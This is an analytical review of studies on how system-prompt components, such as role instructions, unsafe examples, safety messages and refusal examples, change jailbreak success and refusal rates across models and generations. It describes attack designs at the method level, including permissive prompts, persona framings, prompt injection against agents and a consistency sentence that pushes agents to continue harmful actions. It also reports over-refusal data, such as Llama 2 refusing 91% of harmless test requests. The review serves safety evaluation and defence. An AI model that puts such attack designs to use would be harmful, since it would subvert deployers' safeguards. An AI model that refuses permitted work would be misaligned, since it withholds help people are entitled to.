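Unsafe examples may elicit fewer harmful replies than benign ones under such an order because of Llama 3.1's safety training. According to Kim and colleagues, the model's developers reported fine-tuning it to resist long runs of unsafe examples. Those examples may now act as a warning, while benign ones, such as questions about basil and essays, don't. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no instruction tuning, fits this explanation because it gave more harmful replies after unsafe examples and resisted benign ones. The pattern reversed only in the instruction-tuned version. But instruction tuning also teaches a model to obey role instructions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety training.

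Kim and colleagues showed that random text can get around a model's safety measures when combined with an instruction to ignore them, but not that random text alone can do so. A supermarket assistant with an ordinary system message and a long, harmless conversation history is closer to Dai and Patel's setup, where benign exchanges had little effect or made the model safer. Their results don't show whether the model would stay safe if someone added a hostile instruction to that conversation.

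Testing the same model on the same requests under an ordinary and an adverse role instruction could settle most of this. The experiment would combine each instruction with no added text, benign examples, unsafe examples and meaningless text, matching the added texts at several lengths. Kim and colleagues have already tested unsafe examples under both kinds of instruction. Benign examples and meaningless text under the ordinary instruction are the conditions most needed to settle the question.

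## Safety instructions and safe examples: what they add and what their removal costs

Deployers also add text such as safety instructions and examples of refusals to the prompt to make harmful output less likely. Researchers can measure the effect of these components the same way they do for harmful ones, by removing them and seeing how the rate of harmful output changes. They also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. The supermarket's mushroom rule, for example, is useful only if the assistant still explains how to make mushroom soup.

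### Removing Llama 2's default instruction

Meta's Llama 2 chat model came with a default system message that included a safety instruction. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed the message from the 7-billion-parameter version, and its safety score fell from 85.32 to 80.68. The paper is mostly about how fine-tuning damages safety, so the score measures how safe a model stays when its weights (the numbers that training sets) change at random, not the share of harmful requests it refuses.

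To calculate it, Peng and colleagues chose a random direction and moved the weights along it by various amounts, up to half the size of the weights themselves. They sent 80 harmful requests to each altered copy and used a keyword search to identify refusals. The score is the average of

100 − (percentage of harmful requests not refused)

over the altered copies in three random directions, leaving out copies that refused nothing at all. With the default message, then, the copies failed to refuse 14.68% of the requests on average, and without it 19.32%. The unaltered model with its default message failed to refuse only about one request in a larger set of 520, so the 4.64 points say little about the model that people actually used.

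The same test on other models gave very different results.

| Safety score | No message | Own default message | Llama 2's message | Role-play message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.68 | 85.32 | 85.32 | 86.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.10 | has none | 90.40 | 78.40 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 20.78 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 52.65 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 64.90 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.54 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 56.13 | 82.03 | 80.18 | 77.13 |
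| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 73.56 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 81.61 |

Llama 2's score fell by only 4.64 points, compared with 53.33 for the first Mistral model, and it isn't clear that removing the safety instruction caused the drop. Peng and colleagues wrote the role-play message to make models forget their safety training, yet Llama 2 scored higher with it than with its own default message. Five of the six models also scored higher with role-play than with no message at all. Perhaps an empty system message itself lowers the score because it may have been rare in training, as Peng and colleagues suggest for Vicuna. Llama 2's drop may also be close to the noise in the score, since the paper reports both 77.37 and 73.26 for Vicuna v1.5, apparently with the same message.

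Peng and colleagues' conclusion that Llama 2's system message improves safety in every model holds only in comparison with no system message. Two of the models scored higher with their own default system messages.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

Llama 3's first release had no default system message. Peng and colleagues note that Llama 2 could refuse even harmless requests, and that improved training substantially reduced these false refusals in Llama 3. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, measured how much Llama 2's default message contributes to false refusals. They added the message to four models and counted refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound risky. They also tested three of the models with an automated attack that searches for wording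 to get past refusals.

| Without → with Llama 2's message | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.5% → 100% | 40% → 91% | 39.5% → 29.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 67.5% → 90.0% | 9% → 23% | 78.0% → 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5% → 97.5% | 5% → 10% | 58.0% → 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0% → 97.5% | 0% → 3% | not tested |

The safety message made almost no difference to Llama 2 on plain harmful requests, which it already refused, and helped somewhat more under attack. It also raised Llama 2's refusal rate on the harmless XSTest requests from 40% to 91%. Ordinary questions would be refused less often, because XSTest contains only the harmless requests most likely to be wrongly refused. Mistral and Llama 3.1 had a much better trade-off between safety and refusing harmless requests. The XSTest rates are all whole percentages,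 which suggests about 100 requests per model, so the small increases for the two Llama 3.1 models could be chance.

Mistral's 10% also depends on the attack. A different automated method still succeeded 61% of the time with the message in place, compared with 76% without it.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's measures suggest that the message mostly made both models readier to refuse. Mistral's *c*, the reluctance to refuse, drops from 0.44 to −0.27, while its *d*′, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rises only from 1.8 to 2.0. Llama-3.1-8B's *c* drops from 0.17 to −0.34, and its *d*′ rises from 3.0 to 3.2. The milder instructions in Gupta and Tanwisuth's own experiment had the same effect.

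Besides causing refusals, the message lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, from 45.4% to 28.4%. Guessing would give 25%. Si and colleagues suspect that the added text confuses the model about its task. That seems more likely than a loss of knowledge, since the message doesn't change the weights.

Earlier work often overlooked these drawbacks. Si and colleagues surveyed 27 papers on training-free methods, which change a model's behaviour by editing its prompt, internal activations or choice of tokens. They counted five papers that measured refusals of harmless requests, and none of the seven papers on prompt-based methods was among them.

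Safety instructions can be used to block attacks without making a model refuse many more harmless requests. One method compares the model's next-token scores under a safe and an unsafe instruction and penalises the tokens that the unsafe one favours. On Mistral, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 78% to 18%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9% to 12%. But it more than doubled the running time on Llama 2, and it made Llama-3.1-8B refuse fewer plain harmful requests.

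### A small change inside the model

Safety instructions can change refusals a lot, but *The System Prompt Illusion* found that they barely alter the model's internal computation. It compared 17 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, as they read 100 general questions under 20 short system prompts. For each layer of a model, it recorded the activations, the numbers that the layer computes for each token, with and without the prompt. It then compared the two sets using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

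CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

*X* and *Y* hold the two sets of activations, with one row per token and each column shifted so that its average is zero. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets have the same geometry, ignoring rotation and overall scale, and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The study counted a layer as altered if its average CKA was below 0.95. Comparisons under identical prompts gave about 0.997, so random variation alone rarely lowers CKA below 0.95.

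Across the 14 smaller models, persona prompts altered 50.3% of layers on average and format prompts 44.5%. Safety prompts altered 7.3%, which was not distinguishable in the study from the 4.9% for minimal prompts, such as one calling the model a helpful assistant. Length doesn't explain the gap between persona and safety prompts, which averaged 13.8 and 15.0 tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B, persona prompts altered 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%.

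The models' activations did reflect the safety prompts. A simple classifier could identify the category of prompt from the activations at any layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. The study concludes that models encode safety instructions but that the instructions have only a shallow effect, and suggests this is why attackers can get around them.

That conclusion needs evidence that a small internal change means a weak effect on behaviour, and the study's two tests of behaviour don't provide it. In the first, models whose layers changed more also gave more varied answers across prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.761. But this compares whole models, not types of prompt, and it measures variety by how many words the answers share, so replacing a harmful answer with a refusal counts only as a change of wording. In the second, restoring the original activations in the most altered layers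 changed the format of the output more than restoring them in the least altered layers. This test used ten coding questions and counted lines that looked like code, so it didn't measure refusals.

The choice of questions matters even more. They were general and mostly harmless, and a good safety instruction should leave the answers to such questions alone. A Shakespearean persona, by contrast, should change every answer. The low figure for safety prompts may therefore reflect how narrowly they apply. (The safety average also includes one prompt that lifts all restrictions.)

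CKA is also insensitive to small changes. The paper proves that a small change in the activations lowers CKA by at most an amount roughly proportional to the square of the change, so a change a third as large may cause only a ninth of the drop. Yet a small change can be enough to produce a refusal. Earlier work cited in the paper traced refusals to a single direction in the activations, and CKA can't show which way the activations moved along it. That weakens another of the paper's findings, that restrictive and permissive instructions use nearly identical pathways. The two kinds of instruction altered the same layers to a similar degree, but they could have pushed the activations in opposite directions.

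Behavioural results on one of the same models suggest the opposite. In Si and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B failed to refuse 2.5% of harmful requests with Llama 2's message, down from 12% without it. That message is about 130 tokens long, against 15 for the prompts in the internal study, so the results are only loosely comparable. But in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, just three sentences about authorisation and privacy cut GPT-5.2's forbidden tool calls by more than half. A direct test would repeat the internal measurements on harmful requests, restore the original activations layer by layer, and record when the refusals disappear.

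### Refusal examples as a defence

A deployer can also put several examples of refusals before the user's request, a defence that Wei and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper on unsafe examples. In their two-behaviour formula, each refusal example divides the odds of the harmful behaviour by some factor. With the invented values used earlier, the probability of harmful behaviour is 62% after seven unsafe examples, and adding three refusal examples of equal strength would lower it to 2.5%.

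The formula leaves out a third possibility, that the assistant refuses everything. Such an assistant would give exactly the answers in the refusal examples, so those examples are also evidence for this possibility. An example of a benign request with a helpful answer is evidence against it, which is a good reason to include both kinds of example.

Si and colleagues described but did not test the defence that uses only refusal examples. They tested goal prioritisation, which combines a short safety policy, one benign example, one refusal example and a brief safety check before the answer. With this defence, Mistral refused 99% of harmful requests, and the two automated attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. But Mistral also refused 38% of harmless requests, compared with 23% under Llama 2's message and 9% with no defence. Llama 2 refused 82% of harmless requests, fewer than the 91% under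 its own default message. The one benign example evidently did not prevent over-refusal, though the rates might have been higher without it. Further tests would be needed to separate the effect of the examples from that of the policy and the safety check.

The examples also make the prompt longer. On Llama 2, they increased the average input from 86 tokens to 896, compared with 216 tokens with the default message. However, replies got shorter, so the model took slightly less time overall.

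### Adding examples to a safety instruction

Since both kinds of component can protect a model, combining them seems sensible. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, a different team from the one behind *DecodingTrust*, found that the result depends on the instruction. They tested two short safety prompts. The role-oriented one calls the model a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, and the task-oriented one calls it the model's task to give helpful, accurate and safe responses. Both then tell the model to refuse harmful requests. After the instruction, the prompt contained either no examples, three benign examples or three refusal examples. (The paper labels the refusal examples "harmful", after the requests in them.)

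The harmful requests came from AdvBench (520 requests), HarmBench and SG-Bench. The team also used XSTest. They rewrote every request with six known attack techniques, and an automated judge, Qwen3Guard, decided whether each response was safe. The main results cover five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on. The figures below are the shares of safe responses on AdvBench under attack.

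| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role + benign | Role + refusal | Task prompt | Task + benign | Task + refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.5% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 79.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
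| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 52.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Used alone, the role prompt raised safety by about 19 points on average and the task prompt by about 16. Wang and colleagues report that adding benign examples raised safety by a further 2.0 points with the role prompt but lowered it by 6.6 with the task prompt. They report the same pattern for refusal examples, with a gain of 2.2 points with the role prompt and a loss of 8.7 with the task prompt.

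These averages cover different sets of models. Both task-prompt figures include all five models, whereas the +2.2 leaves out the reasoning model, for which every combination was worse than the instruction alone. The +2.0 matches only the average of the three models that improved. On a consistent basis, the changes are:

| Average change in safe responses, in points | Role + benign | Role + refusal | Task + benign | Task + refusal |
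|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Without the reasoning model | +1.4 | +2.2 | −7.0 | −6.9 |

The gain with the role prompt is small at best. The paper's own averages across all four datasets are slightly negative, at −0.6 for benign examples and −0.9 for refusal examples. Without the reasoning model, the change for benign examples is about +0.8, mostly from Pangu. The loss with the task prompt also shrinks when averaged across the four datasets, to −3.0 and −4.0, and the results vary widely.

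Qwen3-8B is an exception to the safety loss that the paper calls consistent. Benign examples raised its safety under the task prompt by 4.7 points on AdvBench and 8.4 on HarmBench. Following the paper's advice never to combine examples with a task-oriented prompt would have made this model less safe.

Benign examples did damage here, whereas Dai and Patel found that they dilute the effect of unsafe ones. This may be because Dai and Patel's prompts had no hostile instructions, while several of the six attack techniques give the model an unrestricted persona. Those techniques are closer to what Kim and colleagues tested, where benign text made models less safe when the models were told to drop their restrictions.

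### What the explanation proves

Wang and colleagues explain the role prompt's gains with a Bayesian argument. The prompt makes a safe assistant more likely, and examples of safe behaviour add evidence for one. They attribute the task prompt's losses to examples drawing the model's attention away from the instruction. A language model gives each earlier token an attention weight, and the weights sum to 1. If every token had the same weight, adding 90 tokens of examples to a 30-token instruction would cut the instruction's share by three quarters.

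Parts of this are proved under certain assumptions. If the model is a mixture of behaviours and the examples are independent given the behaviour, Bayes' theorem gives the update from the examples. If the scores used to compute the attention weights stay the same, the instruction's share of attention must fall as tokens are added.

The link from these results to safety depends on at least two assumptions. The first is that safe behaviour is much more likely than unsafe behaviour to produce the examples. This is reasonable for refusals, but less so for the benign example the paper prints, which asks for the capital of France, because an unsafe assistant would also know the answer. The second is that the model follows the instruction less when the instruction gets a smaller share of attention.

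The proofs also don't explain why the two instructions would differ. The Bayesian argument would apply to a task prompt that asks for safe responses, and the attention argument would apply to a role prompt of similar length (the role prompt has 22 words and the task prompt 26). In Wang and colleagues' definition of the setup, the system prompt comes before the examples, whichever instruction it contains. This conflicts with their claim that the examples push the task instruction into the middle of the prompt, where models use information less well.

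The experiments test whether the changes go in the predicted direction, but they don't test the proposed mechanism. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are hypotheses, and that measuring attention or examining the model's internal states would give stronger evidence. Their theory also predicts that both effects grow with the number of examples, but they always used three. They attribute the larger average loss from refusal examples to those examples being longer. But in Llama 2 and Qwen-7B, refusal examples caused a smaller loss than benign ones, and the refusal example printed in the paper is slightly shorter than the benign one.

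The role and task prompts differ in content as well as framing. The role prompt mentions user safety and asks for firm, polite refusals, while the task prompt mentions accuracy and harm to society. With only one wording of each, any of these differences could be responsible. Testing the explanation would require several wordings of each type, matched in length and content.

### Protecting alone and harming in combination

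Whether a component is protective depends on what it is added to. Examples could make a model safer on a bare request but less safe after an instruction, which would give a negative interaction. Wang and colleagues call the change that examples cause after an instruction an "interaction effect". They never tested examples without an instruction, so their results don't show the interaction in the sense used for the 2023 tests. For Qwen-7B, the share of safe responses was 79.0% with neither component, 96.5% with the task prompt alone and 82.9% with the task prompt and refusal examples. Suppose that refusal examples alone would have given 90%. They would then add 11.0 points on a bare request and remove 13.6 after the task prompt, for an interaction of −24.6 points. A researcher who tested refusal examples only on their own would recommend them, but a deployer who added them to this task prompt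 would make the responses less safe.

The combination in that example is still safer than no defence, but benign examples combined with the task prompt were not. Although the task prompt told the model to refuse, the safety rate was 75.3% for Qwen-7B and 83.0% for Llama 2, each more than three points below the rate with neither component.

The two instructions can be compared without the missing rate for examples alone, because that rate is the same for both and cancels out. Refusal examples did better with the role prompt than with the task prompt in all five models, by 2.1 to 18.1 points, while benign examples did better with the role prompt in only three. The finding for refusal examples is the most reliable in the study, though it comes from one set of three examples and one wording of each instruction.

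How often these combinations make the model refuse harmless requests is unknown, because the paper's refusal rates on XSTest don't separate the defences. Testing each set of examples without an instruction would supply the missing safety rate. Running every version of the prompt on harmless requests without an attack would show how many extra refusals come with the added safety.

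## How the contributions change between model generations

Researchers have so far measured these contributions in particular models, many of which developers have since replaced. A role instruction or a set of unsafe examples might contribute more in a newer model because the model understands and follows its prompt better, or less because the developer has trained it to resist that kind of prompt. Both arguments have some supporting evidence, but they are hard to test because developers change many things at once between releases.

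### What a new generation changes

GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4o and follows instructions more closely. Its safety training is different and probably includes more of the prompt designs that people had published by then (called coverage here). The two models may also have different filters, which are separate programs that block some requests or replies regardless of what the model would have done.

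A rough formula shows why this causes trouble. Suppose that a component produces a harmful reply only if the model understands it (probability *u*) and follows it (*f*), the safety training doesn't stop the reply (1 − *s*), and no filter blocks it (1 − *m*). Then

*p* = *u* × *f* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *m*).

An invented older model with *u* = 0.6, *f* = 0.7, *s* = 0.5 and no filter has a rate of 21%. If *u* and *f* both rise to 0.95 in its successor and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 45%. The successor's safety training would have to stop 77% of these replies, up from 50%, to keep the rate at 21%. If a researcher measured 4.5% on the successor, the cause could be safety training that stops 95% of the replies, or the old safety training plus a filter that blocks nine in ten of the remaining replies. The researcher can't work out four unknowns from *p* alone. Testing more generations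 doesn't help if the developer changed all four each time.

Filters alone can make a large difference. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report published with the model) includes results for prompt injections, attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. In one setting, where the model operated a graphical interface, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Someone comparing an unfiltered model with a filtered successor could mistake a gap of that size for the effect of better training.

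How testers reach a model matters for the same reason. *100 AI Models against IICL attack*, by the security vendor Adversa AI, tested one family of prompt designs on 100 combinations of model and reasoning mode. Adversa reached GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's interface but GPT-5 to GPT-5.3 through a service that gives access to many developers' models. GPT-5.4 looked far less safe than its predecessors, but Adversa admits it can't rule out moderation by the service as a cause. Direct access alone doesn't explain GPT-5.4's high rate, though, because GPT-5.4 Pro was also tested directly and never gave a harmful reply.

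Model generations also differ in their use of reasoning. In the same survey, entries with reasoning switched on gave harmful replies 9.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for those without it, although reasoning made Tencent's models less safe. Newer models are also more likely to run inside an agent, a program that supplies tools and instructions. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) ran an automated attack on GPT-5.5 alone and inside two chemistry agents, with 50 requests each. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and 60% in each agent. Anyone comparing an old model in a plain chat with a new one in an agent would wrongly attribute that increase to the new generation.

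### Why newer models might be affected more

The capability argument has three steps:

1. A component can change a model's output only if the model understands it and follows it.
2. Newer models understand their prompts better and follow instructions more closely.
3. So the component contributes more in newer models, unless safety training improves enough to cancel the gain.

There is good evidence that understanding is necessary. GPT-3.5 could not use some of the encodings in the 2023 tests, so the other components could not have an effect there. *Invitations to Search* (2026), a study of permissive sentences in the system messages of coding agents, also concludes that exploitation requires both permission and capability. In one setup with 50 runs per condition, a character description alone produced no violations, while the description plus a permissive sentence produced them in all 50.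 These results don't show whether the character description helped once the permissive sentence was added. The effect also varied a lot between tasks. Across 30 tasks, an explicitly permissive prompt produced violations in only 27% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs.

In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models to be slightly better or worse at recognising harmful text, instead of comparing models that differ in many ways. They then tested a prompt design that depends on this ability. The design worked more often on all four improved versions and less often on all four worsened ones. Most of the changes were small, but in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at recognising harmful text fell from 79.4% to 71.0% and the design's success rate fell from 81.1% to 24.4%. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely moved, which makes a general loss of ability unlikely.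 However, the researchers used random rewards to make the models worse, which may have disrupted more than this one skill.

Newer models also plausibly follow instructions more closely. *DecodingTrust* offered this explanation for GPT-4's greater toxicity under adversarial system messages, and OpenAI has since trained models specifically to obey their system messages. But supporting the argument requires evidence that a given component's contribution has grown from one generation to the next.

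*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) comes closest to providing it. He wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent has already taken three harmful actions and must choose between two safe actions and two unsafe ones. In one scenario, a student has bought a leaked exam paper and can report it, hand it over for a ruling, keep using it or share the answers. He tested each scenario under a neutral system message and under one with an added sentence demanding consistency with past behaviour. The table gives the share of scenarios in which OpenAI's models chose an unsafe action.

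| Model | Neutral message | With the consistency sentence | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 76% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 85% | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13% | 87% | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% | 93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 96 |

Among the full-sized models, GPT-5.5 chose unsafe actions less often than GPT-4o when given the neutral message, but the added sentence had a larger effect on GPT-5.5. The sentence did little without the harmful history. Even with the sentence, none of the 17 models tested chose an unsafe action more than 8% of the time when all three past actions were safe. The two components therefore interact strongly, by at least 93 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and at least 74 for GPT-4o. The rate for a safe history with the neutral message is missing, but it could only raise these figures.

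Differences between models of the same generation also fit the capability argument. The sentence had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 nano, a moderate effect on GPT-5.4 mini and a very large one on GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rose by 14 points, compared with 98 for the larger Sonnet 4.6. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that the skill that helps large models continue a task from its history also makes them continue a harmful one.

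The small models don't fit this explanation. GPT-5.4 mini is surely more capable than GPT-4o mini, yet its unsafe rate with the added sentence was 22%, compared with 76% for GPT-4o mini. The sentence's contribution also fell, from 36 percentage points to 22. In this one test, the trend between OpenAI's generations was upward for large models and downward for small ones, so capability can't be the only cause.

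The rates also differ between experiments. A follow-up experiment varied how many of the past actions were harmful, and its condition with three harmful actions and the consistency sentence seems identical to the main test. Claude Opus 4.7 chose an unsafe action about 70% of the time in the follow-up and 91% in the main test. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rates were 5% and 22%. Rodríguez Salgado interprets the lower figure for Opus as a sign of a more gradual response, but that doesn't explain why the same condition gave two results. These discrepancies are larger than the 15-point difference between the rises for GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, but far too small to affect the contrast between GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions.

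The study ran each model once on each scenario per condition, with reasoning switched off where the developer allowed it. The models picked from a list instead of writing harmful text. One person wrote all the scenarios and decided which actions counted as unsafe. The study is still valuable because it changes one sentence and keeps everything else the same across several model generations.

A broader objection is that greater capability can also make a model safer. A model that understands a prompt better is more likely to detect that a disguised request is harmful, so *u* and *s* in the formula may rise together. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the security vendor Cisco, cites meta-analyses that link success rates on single-turn tests to growth in capability rather than to progress on safety. If that is right, some of the improvement that seems to come from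 better safety training is a side effect of greater capability.

The clause about safety training keeping pace also makes the argument hard to refute, because a rise in a component's contribution counts as support and a fall can be attributed to safety training. Testing the argument requires an independent measure of safety training, which could be how well refusals last. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) put agents under continued pressure after they had refused a harmful request and recorded how often they gave in. GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed 52% of its refusals, GPT-4o more than a quarter and GPT-5.6 Sol at most 10%. The rate fell with each of these GPT models, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, reversed 47%.

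### Why known designs might stop working

The coverage argument leads to the opposite expectation:

1. Developers train their models to resist the prompt designs they know about.
2. Newer models have had more of this training, against more designs.
3. So the components of known designs contribute less in newer models.

Nothing follows about designs that the developer has never seen.

Llama 3.1's developers reported training it against long runs of unsafe examples, and Dai and Patel suspect that GPT-OSS-20B was trained the same way. For most closed models, outsiders can only infer what the training covered.

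A 2023 prompt that combined a role instruction with unsafe examples produced harmful replies to 70.9% of requests on GPT-4 in plain English. Hoang and colleagues included the design, apparently in its plain-language form, among the older methods they tried on newer models with 520 requests each. It succeeded on 0% of requests with GPT-4o, 6.7% with GPT-5 Chat and 0.2% with GPT-5. Removing a component therefore can't lower GPT-5's rate by more than 0.2 points, whereas on GPT-4 it lowered the rate by nearly 70. The requests and the judge were different, but that can hardly account for so large a change. The same design still succeeded 77.7% of the time on DeepSeek V3.2, a recent and capable model, so a new model evidently doesn't resist an old design automatically.

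Most other published designs also became less effective. Six of the older methods in the comparison succeeded at least 5% of the time on GPT-4o, and all six did worse on GPT-5 Chat, by 6 to 60 percentage points. Two others rose from under 2% to between 6% and 7%. Of the six methods that succeeded at least 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five were less effective on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The sixth rose from 9.0% to 77.1%, which is hard to reconcile with steadily growing coverage.

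*Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RETROCOT)* (Hajizadeh, 2026) found that a persona and a framing each produced harmful replies to 5% of 20 requests on GPT-4o when used alone, but to 50% when combined. The combined effect was 40 points larger than the sum of the separate effects, with a 95% margin of roughly 26 points because the sample was so small. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini refused the full prompt on all 50 requests, yet complied with a later variation on 52% and 48% of them. This pattern is what we would expect if the newer models had been trained on the original design but not on the variation. Hajizadeh infers that they had been trained on it because their refusals named the framing, but a sufficiently capable model might also recognise a design it had not seen in training. The study tested only small models from the GPT-5 generation, and the later variation gave them text that GPT-4o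 had already written, which may have made it easier for them to comply.

Some improvements also came before the relevant prompt designs were published, which suggests that training on those specific designs did not cause them. In Adversa's survey, the rate of harmful replies fell from 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, before Polyakov and Kuznetsov published the design in 2026. Google may have trained on something similar or found the weakness itself, but general safety training would explain the fall just as well. The survey used only five requests, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for harmful requests in general.

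The rates may also fall because people tune prompt designs to the models they have. They try many versions and keep the one that works best. That version will exploit the quirks of those models and usually do worse on any other model, even one with no better safety training. Old designs would then appear to become less effective with each generation, and new designs would appear to exploit new weaknesses. A fair comparison needs designs that nobody has tuned to either generation.

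### GPT-4o, GPT-5 and differences between developers

Neither argument is about the overall rate of harmful output, which depends on all the components together. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), researchers at the data company Appen, measured that rate in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* by giving the same 726 prompts to two generations of models. Professional red teamers wrote the prompts, half text-only and half text with an image, and people rated how harmful the replies were.

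| Attack success rate | All prompts | Text only | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

GPT-5's higher overall rate comes entirely from prompts with images; it did slightly better than GPT-4o on text alone. The newer GPT and Claude models also gave fewer outright refusals, so part of the change may be in how they decline.

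Different people rated the two generations, 17 in the first round and 12 in the second, and a stricter second group would make the newer models look worse. The paper's text also gives much lower rates for GPT-4o (4% to 7%) than its table does. Ford and colleagues say they can't attribute the differences to particular causes, because they used the models through an API, which doesn't show how the models were trained or moderated. The rates are for whole prompts, so they don't show which component's contribution changed.

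Other comparisons find that the developer matters more than the generation. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested several generations of Llama and Qwen models on a dataset about demographic groups. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, wrongful refusals rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Qwen models refused little in every generation. The study concludes that the aims of a developer's safety training matter more than scale, though it doesn't claim this for future models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), however, found that robustness sometimes rose and sometimes fell between versions, and that the changes were uneven across types of harm.

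The effect of one prompt component can differ just as sharply between developers. In a 2026 ablation with 520 requests per model, Hoang and colleagues found that a permissive system prompt alone had a success rate of 82.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 80.2% on DeepSeek V3.2, and under 1% on each of GPT-4o, GPT-5 Chat, GPT-5 and Qwen3 235B.

Neither argument explains this result. If capability and instruction following determined the effect, GPT-5 should have been affected at least as much as the other models. If coverage grew steadily over time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 should have resisted a kind of prompt that has been public for years. The component's addition effect was near zero in both OpenAI generations, so a study of OpenAI models alone would have found no effect in either generation, while a study of Claude models alone would have found a very large effect. The ablation used only one wording of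 the system prompt, and another wording might have reversed the order of the models.

### A test that could separate the causes

A sound test would send the same requests to both generations with every combination of the components. A role instruction, a safety instruction and a set of unsafe examples, each present or absent, give eight combinations. Each model needs its own analysis because the same change to a prompt can have opposite effects in different models. In a study of tool calls by Nawal and colleagues, adding the harmful action to an otherwise neutral request reduced tool calls in most models but raised them by 13.6 points in Mistral-7B.

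The quantity of interest is the change in the interaction. For each request *r*, let *I*ᵣ be the interaction between two components, calculated from the share of repeated runs that the judge labels harmful. The change between generations is then

*D* = average over all requests of (*I*ᵣ in the new model − *I*ᵣ in the old model).

Because the requests are the same, the uncertainty can be estimated directly from the spread of these differences. With one run per condition and rates near 50%, the test would need roughly 770 requests for a 95% margin of error of 10 percentage points. With 20 requests, the margin would be about 62 points. Repeated runs and rates closer to zero would reduce the number of requests needed.

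*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) is a good example to follow for simple comparisons between two conditions. It used the same 300 requests in every condition and applied McNemar's test, which counts only the requests whose verdict changed. If a component makes 40 replies harmful and 20 harmless, chance alone would split those 60 changes at least that unevenly about one time in 70. The study made 30 comparisons, so it used a stricter standard of evidence for each. Otherwise, one or two would look significant by luck.

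A test across model generations should also use several wordings of each instruction and several sets of examples. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested each request in five forms. The share of requests with at least one unsafe answer was 1.3 to 2.2 times the share for the original wording alone. Some of that increase could come from asking five times, so the study also ran the original wording five times to measure the effect of repetition alone.

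The model versions must stay fixed. Rodríguez Salgado used dated versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI doesn't update, whereas a general name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to different versions over time. But old versions eventually become unavailable. Hoang and colleagues could not complete their comparison for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic stopped offering it through its interface in May 2026. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem. Some, such as OLMo, also come with intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can compare training stages within one generation. Both models should use the same reasoning setting, or the test should include that setting as a further factor.

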